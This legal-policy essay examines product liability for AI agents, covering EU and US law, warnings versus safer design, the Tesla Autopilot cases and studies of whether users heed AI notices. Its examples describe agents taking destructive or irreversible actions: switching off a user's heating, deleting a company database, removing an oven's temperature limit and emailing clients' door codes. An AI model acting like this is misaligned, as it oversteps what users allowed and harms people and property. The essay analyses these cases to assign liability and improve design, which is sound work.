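The directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products placed on the market that day covered by neither the new directive nor the 1985 one, until a correction in May 2026. Agents that were on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, though a claimant could argue that a new model released later is a new product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state misses that deadline, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive directly against a company, but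 courts there would have to read existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

The UK has left the EU and won't adopt the directive. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also forbids contract terms that limit liability for defective products, but it covers "goods or electricity", so the status of downloaded or hosted software is uncertain.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, would go further than the EU directive by covering financial loss. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. Someone who alleges careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The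 separate strict liability claim doesn't have that requirement.

The bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". Among private parties, only individuals can sue, alone or as a class, so the cleaning firm's owner could probably claim for her gloves only if she runs the firm in her own name, not through a company. She would argue that the agent should have questioned an order ten times the size she asked for. The provider could not rely on a term that waives her rights or "unreasonably limits liability", and a $120 cap on a $3,600 loss might well be unreasonable. The bill also forbids terms that rule out "any forum or procedure", which seems aimed at arbitration clauses and class waivers.

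Under the bill, anyone who uses an AI system is a deployer, including the owner. She would be liable to others as if she were the developer only if she substantially modified the agent, intentionally misused it, or the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The last condition could hurt a small firm that buys an agent from an obscure foreign company. The bill has no general rule on a claimant's own carelessness, so state law on shared fault would probably still apply.

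If Congress passed the bill, it would cover lawsuits filed afterwards, even over harm that happened earlier. The bill looks unlikely to pass soon. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as before the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced at the end of August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

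## Whether a warning can replace a safer design

A provider that can't enforce its disclaimer against an injured user can still rely on the same words as a warning. The provider of the agent that turned off the retired man's heating had told him to check the agent's work. If that was an adequate warning, he has no warnings-defect claim. The provider would also argue that the warning made the design reasonably safe, because a user who followed it would not have ended up in hospital. Most US courts now count a warning in the design's favour but don't let the warning alone excuse a dangerous design.

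### What makes a warning adequate

Judges look at what a warning contains, how prominent it is, when it appears and who needs to understand it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained Florida's rule on content in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling about a fatal Tesla crash. Under that rule, a warning must make the harmful consequences apparent, including any risk of serious injury or death. The car's screen told the driver to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not what might happen if he didn't, so the judge regarded these messages as closer to instructions than to warnings.

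Many agent disclaimers are weak because they don't name the specific harm that could follow. Anthropic's terms tell users to confirm that the agent's actions are accurate, but don't mention any injury that could result if they don't. A notice that an assistant can be inaccurate does mention a risk, but it wouldn't alert users to the danger of letting an agent control their heating. An adequate warning might say that the agent can turn the heating off completely, and that this can cause hypothermia or burst pipes.

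Even a well-worded warning can fail because of where the maker puts it. In *Thomas v. Bombardier* (2010), the product carried two riders but only the driver could easily see the warning, and the court let a jury decide whether that was adequate. A warning deep in an agent's terms of service is open to a similar complaint.

A warning is most useful when the user can still act on it. The Tesla driver saw an alert that his cruise control would not brake, but that was about 66 seconds before the crash. Another alert appeared 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, shut off. An agent's user may accept the terms months before the harm occurs.

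The maker must also consider who will use the product. In *Stanley Industries v. W.M. Barr* (1992), a company sold linseed oil in Miami with a label in English, but the workers who used it read Spanish. The court let a jury decide whether the label needed Spanish or pictures. In a decision published by the New York State Courts, judges called a warning superfluous because the injured child couldn't read.

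Agents make it harder for a warning to replace a safer design, because the warning's reader may be software. Railway warned in its documentation that its deletion command was permanent, but Cursor's agent selected the command and sent it to PocketOS's database, so nobody at PocketOS had a reason to look it up beforehand.

### Obvious dangers and safer alternatives

A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, since people already know about it. New York courts have applied this rule to diving headfirst into a pool four feet deep. AI providers can argue that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, so a user who relies on it without checking needs no further warning.

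The answer depends on how specifically a court describes the danger. Tesla argued that every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. The Florida judge thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether this danger was obvious. She noted that the name "Autopilot" could mislead people and that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called cars with the system safer than human drivers. The same reasoning applies to the man, who knew that AI makes mistakes but may not have known that an agent asked to save money on heating could decide to do without heating. A provider that warns only of mistakes in general is warning people about the part of the danger they already know.

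A user who understands the danger may still not know how to avoid it. *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1999, concerned Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who lost his hand in a meat grinder. He had recently immigrated, had been on the job for a week and had used the grinder two or three times. Hobart, the maker, had supplied the grinder with a safety guard, but someone at the shop had removed it, and nothing on the machine told workers to use one.

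Hobart argued that meat grinders are obviously dangerous. The court replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do what they want. It compared a road sign that says only "Danger-Steep Grade" with one that also suggests a detour, since drivers who can see the hill may not know about the other road. A jury could therefore find that Hobart should have told workers that guards existed and to use the grinder only with one. Bowbeer and Killoran discuss this as a duty to warn of safer alternatives in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*.

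This is a practical standard for agents. "AI can make mistakes" is like the sign about the hill. The man would have learned much more from being told to set a minimum temperature on the thermostat itself before connecting the agent. PocketOS would have benefited from being told it could give the agent a token that worked only in the test environment, if such a token was available.

In *Liriano*, though, the jury put only 5% of the companies' liability on Hobart and 95% on the employer, and a second jury assigned Liriano a third of the fault. Other claims over grinders have failed completely. According to New York Appellate Digest's *Distributor’s and Seller’s Motions for Summary Judgment*, a state appeals court rejected the design claim of a man who lost several fingers when he reached into a running grinder for a piece of cheese. The court considered the danger open and obvious, and the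 man's own actions the sole legal cause of his injury.

### Whether the user would have followed the warning

A claimant must also show that a better warning would have prevented the injury, but nobody can prove how they would have responded to a warning they never saw. Many states therefore apply a "heeding presumption", which presumes that the user would have followed an adequate warning and lets the maker present evidence to the contrary. The court in *Liriano* reached a similar result with different reasoning. Because the lack of such a warning tends to cause exactly this kind of injury, the court required Hobart to produce evidence that Liriano would have been hurt anyway.

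In Florida, a user who never read a warning usually can't blame its wording for an accident. This can favour a provider that buries bad warnings in long terms, because few users will have read them. But the rule doesn't apply when the maker is responsible for the user's failure to read the warning. The Tesla driver admitted that he hadn't read the manual on the car's touchscreen, but the judge still let the claim go to a jury because an expert said the warnings were hard to find there.

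Agent providers may have unusually good evidence of what a user would have done if warned. Suppose the man had approved 300 prompts in a month, most of them in under a second. The provider could use that record to rebut the presumption by arguing that he would have ignored one more message. But the same record would also be evidence that the provider knew its prompts weren't working, which would help him argue that it should have built in a minimum temperature instead.

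### Why comment l replaced comment j

The second Restatement was much more favourable to sellers on this point. Comment j to section 402A, published in 1965, let a seller who gave a warning "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". It added that a product was not defective if it carried such a warning and was safe for anyone who followed it. Applied to agents, this rule would give providers a nearly complete defence. An agent is fairly safe if a competent person checks every step, so a provider would only have to tell users to do that.

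Under comment l to section 2 of the third Restatement, published in 1998, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. The reason given is that a warning may not reach some users, and others may be inattentive or have too little motivation to follow it. If no reasonable alternative design exists, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

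The drafters illustrate the rule with a worker who jumps onto the back step of a moving garbage truck, loses his balance and gets his foot caught in the compactor. The truck carried a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still claim that the truck needed a guard, because a warning can't keep someone from slipping.

The Texas Supreme Court had to choose between the two comments in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was leaning over a 16-inch tyre, fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim, when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned users never to combine those sizes or lean over a tyre while inflating it. Martinez didn't criticize the label, but argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the ring of wire that holds a tyre to its rim.

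The evidence for the stronger bead was good. A Goodrich expert testified that on a mismatched rim the existing bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the alternative would hold until at least 130. Competitors were using the alternative by the early 1980s, and Goodrich began using it in another type of tyre in 1991, a year after making this one. The jury blamed Goodrich for the whole accident and awarded $5.5 million, plus punitive damages that an appeals court later removed.

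The Texas Supreme Court upheld the result by five votes to four. It refused to follow comment j and held that a jury should weigh the warning along with the other evidence about the design. Martinez's explanation for ignoring part of the label was that he had taken a 16-inch tyre off that rim and assumed the rim was 16 inches too.

Justice Nathan Hecht agreed in his dissent that comment j was wrong, since people often disregard instructions. But he thought a judge should sometimes be able to end a case because a warning works well enough. Martinez had changed about a thousand tyres, had seen the picture, and knew not to lean over. Only one other person had ever claimed an injury from a tyre with a label like this. The stronger bead would make an explosion less likely but not impossible, whereas Martinez could have avoided injury by standing to one side. Hecht added that careful customers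 pay higher prices to compensate careless ones.

Hecht's strongest point is that standing to one side would have protected Martinez even though he was wrong about the rim. His point about the number of claims is less convincing, because nobody knew how many mechanics had tried to combine the two sizes. The majority's rule also suits agents better, because their users often don't know they are in the situation the warning describes. PocketOS did not know that its token could delete data, just as Martinez did not know the size of the rim. So an instruction to keep the agent away from dangerous tokens would not have helped, though one to review each command might have, if someone could realistically have followed it.

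### "Review before running"

Suppose an engineer at a bakery uses a coding agent to update the program that controls an industrial oven. While tidying the code, the agent removes a temperature limit. The oven overheats and burns her. The provider had told her to review all code before running it.

If the agent only writes code and waits, this is a fair instruction. It is like a label that tells people to unplug a blender before cleaning it, which takes a little time but doesn't make the blender less useful. The engineer still gets her code, and she can test it before it reaches the oven.

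A warning to review every action will not keep many users safe if the provider sells the agent as one that works unattended. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in an hour and a careful review of each takes a minute. Reviewing them all would take a user three hours and twenty minutes, which may be longer than doing the job herself. The warning asks her to give up the function she bought, and if she had intended to obey it, she would have had no reason to buy the agent. The provider knows this when it designs the agent, since it advertises the hours that users will save. Under the third Restatement, a jury may consider how a company markets its product when it judges the design.

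An instruction to review only the actions that affect the real oven could work. If there are only five among the 200, reviewing them would take five minutes. But if the provider's software can pick out those five, it can also stop and wait for approval before running them, which is a safer design than a warning. The provider may fairly reply that it can't know which systems are dangerous in every workplace, while the engineer knows which are dangerous in hers. That justifies asking her to list the equipment the agent must not touch without permission, but not leaving her to find five dangerous commands among 200.

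The provider would be in a much better position if it had supplied a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system in which the agent can't affect real equipment. Suppose the sandbox was on by default and testing the new program there would have taken ten minutes, but the engineer, who has worked with ovens for a decade, turned it off. She then continued despite a warning that the agent could change safety limits on connected machines and start a fire.

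She would struggle to propose a safer design. The provider can't make the sandbox permanent, because somebody eventually has to run the program on the real oven. Her experience would count against her too. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), California's Supreme Court held that a maker need not warn trained professionals of dangers they should already know about, in that case a toxic gas that can form when a technician heats refrigerant. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that users should bear more responsibility the better able they are to make informed decisions about using an agent. His example is a doctor who uses an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate. He also concedes that some systems are too complex for a warning to convey their risks, and would hold developers more accountable for those.

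Default settings could decide a lawsuit over an AI app. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), lawyers at BakerHostetler, imagine such a case in *USA Trends and Developments*. A company builds safety features into its app but leaves them off so that new users sign up more easily, and its engineers testify before trial that more friction would have reduced adoption. The lawyers expect disclaimers to offer little protection once jurors consider whether the harm was foreseeable and the design reasonable. Because the scenario is invented, this is a prediction rather than evidence of how juries behave.

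### How juries have treated instructions to supervise

Juries have heard this argument in cases about Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. The industry calls this Level 2 automation. After a crash, Tesla typically points to its instructions that drivers supervise the system, and the other side argues that the design encourages them not to.

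*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot and pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

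The evidence against McGee was strong. He knew that the car wasn't self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job. He would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." The plaintiffs' own expert accepted that he might have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot.

The evidence about the design was also strong. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible alert and did not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking.

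McGee had also ignored the system's warnings many times. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he often got it back by pulling over and shifting into Park and then back into Drive. On his last trip he had already had one lockout and five audible warnings. One of the plaintiffs' experts proposed that the system disable Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. McGee described Autopilot as a "copilot" that he expected to avoid crashes, which explains how he could accept responsibility for the car and still rely on the software.

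In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned most of the fault to McGee, whose failure to supervise reduced Tesla's share but did not remove it. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs, as Fortune (2025) reported before the trial. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

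In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

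The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups make the best case for Tesla in their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that ordinary buyers didn't expect the features the plaintiffs wanted, such as a camera to monitor the driver. Automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that aren't there, and the car behind might then hit it. They warn that companies will leave out useful safety technology if adding some of it makes them liable for not adding more.

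The point about false braking is serious, because a safer design has to be safer overall. The argument is weaker against the feature that would have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads. The plaintiffs had evidence that Cadillac's Super Cruise already did this by 2019, and the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers in 2017.

Tesla has won other trials. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a median on a city street while on Autopilot. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car didn't drive itself. In October 2023, a jury in Riverside, California, voted nine to three that a manufacturing defect had not caused the crash that killed Micah Lee and injured his two passengers. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on.

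These verdicts are consistent with *Benavides* because the juries heard different facts and theories. Hsu was the driver, so Tesla could argue that she had ignored its instructions to her. The victims in Key Largo had received no instructions. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that if McGee himself had sued, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states. A warning that the user ignored may therefore protect a provider from the user's claim but not from a bystander's.

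### Regulators and the choice between supervising and driving

The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, also concluded that telling drivers to pay attention was not enough. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all its cars on US roads, because Autosteer's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent alerts, additional checks, and suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. After further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA began investigating in April 2024 whether the update had worked. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. Agent providers that let users turn off approval prompts could face the same criticism.

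California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website said that drivers had to supervise these features, but the department argued that a disclaimer doesn't cure a misleading label by contradicting it. In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive and said it would suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state unless Tesla changed the marketing in time. Tesla avoided the suspension in February 2026 by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing.

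Buyers have found it harder to sue together over Tesla's marketing. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court broke up a class action over self-driving claims because the buyers couldn't prove that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. People who sue over an agent advertised as working while they sleep could have the same problem.

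By contrast, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 counts a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for most offences arising from how the vehicle drives itself, such as running a red light. They must still take over if the vehicle signals them to with enough time to respond, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. Under a separate 2018 Act, the insurer compensates injured people first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

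If a car needs supervision, the driver stays responsible, but the company may not market it in a way that suggests it drives itself. The government has said it aims to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. No similar rule applies to software agents, so a provider can advertise unattended work and still make the user responsible for supervising it.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

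Drivers have a legal duty to control their cars, regardless of what Tesla writes in its manual. They also need a licence and know the basic rules. An agent's user has no such training, and the only instruction to supervise the agent usually comes from the provider. A jury may therefore assign her less blame than McGee received.

McGee could also have prevented the crash by looking up and braking. Even the plaintiffs' experts agreed that in the last five seconds he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid it. An agent's user is rarely in that position. The man was asleep while the agent worked on a remote computer, so only the provider's software could have stopped the command in time.

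Most losses from agents are also purely financial, so product liability law rarely covers them, however poor the warnings were.

Some of Tesla's defences would be harder for an agent provider to use. Braking for a hazard that isn't there can cause a collision, but an agent can usually pause without hurting anyone. It could leave the heating on until the man woke up and answered, at the cost of a few hours' gas. On the other hand, it is easier to limit a car to suitable roads than an agent to suitable tasks. Cadillac could map the highways where its system worked, but no agent provider can list every email that is safe to send. A provider can more realistically identify types of action that could injure someone, such as changing the settings on a heater or an oven, and make the agent wait for approval before taking them.

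## Whether people read terms and heed warnings

The law holds the cleaning firm's owner to what a careful person would have noticed, but researchers have found that almost nobody reads online terms. People heed warnings more often, though how often depends heavily on the warning's design and how much trouble it is to comply.

### Who opens the terms

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it. Opening a licence takes almost no effort, so the researchers concluded that the obstacle is the work of reading and understanding it.

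Bakos and colleagues designed the study to test the "informed minority" argument against regulating standard terms, which holds that sellers in a competitive market must offer everyone decent terms if enough buyers care about them. Suppose an AI provider has a million subscribers paying $20 a month, and two in every 1,000 open its terms. If all 2,000 left because of a $100 liability cap, the provider would lose $40,000 of its $20 million monthly revenue. It might well decide that a higher cap would cost more.

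Browsing records can't show why people skipped the licence. Some shoppers may have assumed that all software licences are much the same, and skipping one is sensible if that is true. The study also can't show whether anyone read the terms later, such as during installation.

Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* used browsing data on software shoppers and found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it. Shoppers who read the licence were equally likely to buy however one-sided its terms were. The finding about purchases is hard to interpret, because shoppers who disliked one licence may have expected the same terms from every competitor. Users of AI agents would often be right to expect the same terms from competing products.

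To test whether people notice objectionable terms, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and other clauses covered sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. 98% of participants missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on a text that takes about 16 minutes to read. Those who refused the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them.

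Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* reports that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class. They had little at stake, and anyone who noticed the clause about the child may have thought it was a joke. But students are not the only people who click through such terms. In a later version of the experiment, 83.4% of participants accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ".

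No court would enforce either clause, so people who trust courts to strike out absurd terms lose nothing by skipping them. Missing a $100 liability cap is riskier because US courts often enforce caps. The experiment also can't show whether people would have refused the terms if they had understood them.

### Where a warning can fail

A warning requires less of people than a contract does, since it can be a single sentence that appears when the danger does. But it works only if the user notices it, understands it, believes that it applies to them and then acts on it.

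For the retired man whose agent turned off the heating, the warning could have failed at any of these stages. He might never have looked at the screen where it appeared. If he did, he might have thought "AI can make mistakes" referred to factual errors, not to actions like turning off the heating. He might have understood the risk but believed a thermostat was too simple for an agent to get wrong. Even if he believed the warning, he was asleep when he needed to act on it.

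Web browsers provide good evidence that people heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and past a quarter of Chrome's. They also continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure, but past 70.2% of Chrome's.

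Design explains part of that difference. Firefox made people click several times to continue past an SSL warning, while Chrome required one click. Google later tested six alternative warnings in Chrome, displaying them 130,754 times, and found that copying Firefox's design reduced the gap without closing it. The two browsers also had different users. Continuing is not always a mistake, because many SSL warnings result from harmless errors in website setup. The data don't show how many people came to harm.

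Unlike most AI notices, these browser warnings fill the window and block the page, so a user who does nothing stays safe. A user can ignore a line under a chat box that says the AI can make mistakes and carry on. Blocking can work even on people who don't fully understand the danger. Better designs have led more people to heed browser warnings, although earlier research suggests that many still don't understand them, according to Google Research's *Adrienne Porter Felt*, a page listing Felt's publications.

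### Repetition and effort

People respond less and less to a message they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues observed this with brain scans in an experiment published in 2015. Activity in the parts of the brain that process images dropped sharply the second time people saw the same security warning. In a later experiment, they scanned people over a five-day working week and tracked their eye movements. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered overnight.

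Because brain scans measure attention rather than decisions, the team also ran a three-week field experiment. Participants saw warnings about what each app could access as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings much less often by the end, but compliance fell far more slowly among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Users will therefore probably soon stop noticing an AI notice that appears in the same words and the same place under every answer. A provider could vary the notice's appearance, or show it only when the risk is unusually high. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of alerts.

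In a 1997 meta-analysis of experiments, Eli Cox, Michael Wogalter and colleagues found that people behaved more safely on average when a physical product carried a warning, though the effect varied widely between studies. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Jennifer Argo and Kelley Main looked separately at whether people noticed, read, remembered and obeyed warning labels. They found that people were less likely to obey a warning when doing so took more time or effort.

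In the 1980s, Wogalter and colleagues gave people a chemistry task whose instructions warned them to wear a mask and gloves. Most people put on the mask and gloves when they were nearby, but few did when they had to fetch them from further away, even though the danger and the warning were the same.

Following an instruction to check an agent's work often takes extra effort. The owner could confirm a glove order in seconds if the agent showed her the quantity beside her original request. If she had to log in to the supplier's website and find the order, she would probably check less often, however clearly the provider had told her to.

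### What AI notices change

Most people already know that AI can make mistakes, as the standard notice warns. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. In it, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked results at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. One respondent wrote that AI was meant to be quick and checking was "an extra step".

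Some respondents checked only answers that looked suspicious, so they would miss a plausible error, such as an order for 400 boxes in a tidy confirmation email. People liked being told to verify results more than being told that AI makes mistakes, but this preference doesn't show which wording makes them check.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) observed people checking a chatbot's answers and found that 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once. Using it once doesn't mean that they checked everything that needed checking. Those who trusted the chatbot most preferred to ask it more questions instead of consulting outside sources, so they were checking its answers against its other answers.

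Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the experiments on how people respond to AI errors. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most studies measure only reliance, so their results don't show whether someone rejected an answer because they had checked it or because they distrusted AI in general. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies reviewed.

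One of those studies tested a warning worded almost exactly like the one in ChatGPT. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students with the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, and students without it 15.3%.

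The warning may still be useful to some people. The students gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people usually give to advice in such experiments, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. The result is also imprecise, because the data are compatible with the warning halving or doubling the odds that a student would switch. Since the cases had no single right answer, the researchers couldn't test whether the warning improved accuracy.

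Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a more encouraging result. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions of the kind used in US law school admission tests and to count the contents of jars in two photographs. After answering each question, participants read advice from the model GPT-4o and could then change their answer. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be wrong about half the time. For about 100 participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

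On the logic questions, when the advice differed from their first answer, people who saw the reminder followed good advice 71% of the time and bad advice 44% of the time. Without the reminder, the figures were 66% and 56%. The reminder therefore made people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. But it didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their final answers, and it didn't clearly help them judge advice about the jars.

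Participants couldn't follow the reminder because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. The reminder may have made them think harder, but the experiment couldn't measure whether it would lead them to check. They also saw it only four times, too few to show how well it would work after months of use.

Evidence from people's own reports is weaker. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people how they would respond to medical advice from a chatbot. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but the scenarios also differed in accuracy and tone, so the disclaimer's effect is hard to isolate. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small student survey, asked 52 people how much a disclaimer had influenced them. For texts about AI, the average rating was 3.11 out of 5 with a banner at the top and 3.12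 with no disclaimer. People evidently find it hard to judge how much a notice affects them.

A notice can also fail when nearly everyone sees it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the label added almost no new information.

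A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. This cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points. The experiment tested persuasion rather than mistakes, but it suggests that a notice works better when it tells people something specific that they don't already know.

Blanchard and colleagues point to similar evidence from an experiment in which people caught more AI mistakes after reading about where the system tended to fail. People also seem to rely less on an AI's wrong answers when it cites sources, probably because the answers are easier to check. A provider that knows its agent sometimes adds a zero to quantities could tell the owner so and show her the two numbers side by side.

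Nearly all of these experiments concern advice, so even the positive results may overstate how much a notice would help someone whose agent acts before they can check its decision. Warnings that prompt users to approve individual actions also have problems.

### How often AI systems still show notices

Disclaimers within AI answers became much rarer between 2022 and 2025, at least in medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked successive models 500 medical questions, three times each. They looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model they tested to 0.97% for 2025 models.

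How often chatbots give medical disclaimers depends heavily on whether advice to see a doctor counts as one. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Only 11% of the answers said that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise, but 85% recommended consulting a professional. The 85% figure is less reliable because human reviewers often disagreed about what counted as such a recommendation. Qwen 3.5 Plus included a not-a-doctor statement in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the models each did so in fewer than 2%.

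The two studies used different questions, so the higher figure in 2026 doesn't show that notices have returned. Both teams also accessed the models through APIs, which don't display the permanent notices an app may show. Losing a repeated statement that the system is not a doctor may matter little if the answer tells people whom to see instead, because they can act on that. Neither study offers a comparable count for agents that act on a user's behalf.

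### What courts can do with this evidence

Contract law generally holds people to terms they had a fair chance to read, so this research doesn't free the owner from the terms she accepted. She could argue that a harsh clause took her by surprise, which California courts consider when deciding whether a clause is unconscionable. But users could argue this about nearly every online contract, and courts still enforce most of them.

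Evidence that people ignore warnings is more useful in a product liability case. The retired man could cite it to show that the provider should have expected users to ignore a general notice, and so should have built in a minimum temperature. The provider's own records of how users behave would be stronger evidence than an experiment on medical students.

The research could also reduce the user's share of the blame, though less reliably. A juror who learns that hardly anyone follows a particular instruction may wonder whether it was reasonable to expect the user to follow it. But jurors ask what a reasonable person would have done, and common behaviour can still be careless, as when most drivers on a road are speeding.

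The same studies could hurt him if he complained only about the wording of the warning. To overcome any presumption that he would have followed an adequate warning, the provider would cite the results from the medical students and argue that better wording would have changed nothing. He could reply that browser warnings work much better when they stop people at the moment of danger, but he would then have to ask for a change to how the agent works as well as to what its warning says.

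## Whether people can supervise an agent that runs on its own

An approval prompt can make an agent wait for its user's answer, much as a full-page browser warning does, but it still relies heavily on the user. If the cleaning firm's agent had asked permission before emailing the door codes, the owner would still have had to notice the request, understand what the email would do, have time to look at it and be able to stop it in order to prevent the burglary.

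Any of these can fail. She might not look at her phone on a Sunday. She couldn't tell from a prompt reading "Reply to supplier?" that the reply contained her clients' door codes. If it was the thirtieth prompt that day, she might look at it for only two seconds. A stop button helps only before the harm is done, and the command that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

### Four ways to check an agent

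Software developers have had the most practice at supervising agents. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set rules in advance, plan jobs with the agent, watch it work and review the results. Many agents also ask for approval as they work.

Users have the best chance of stopping an irreversible action if they must approve each action before it runs, but they then have to stay while the agent works. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that if its coding agent asks about every command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

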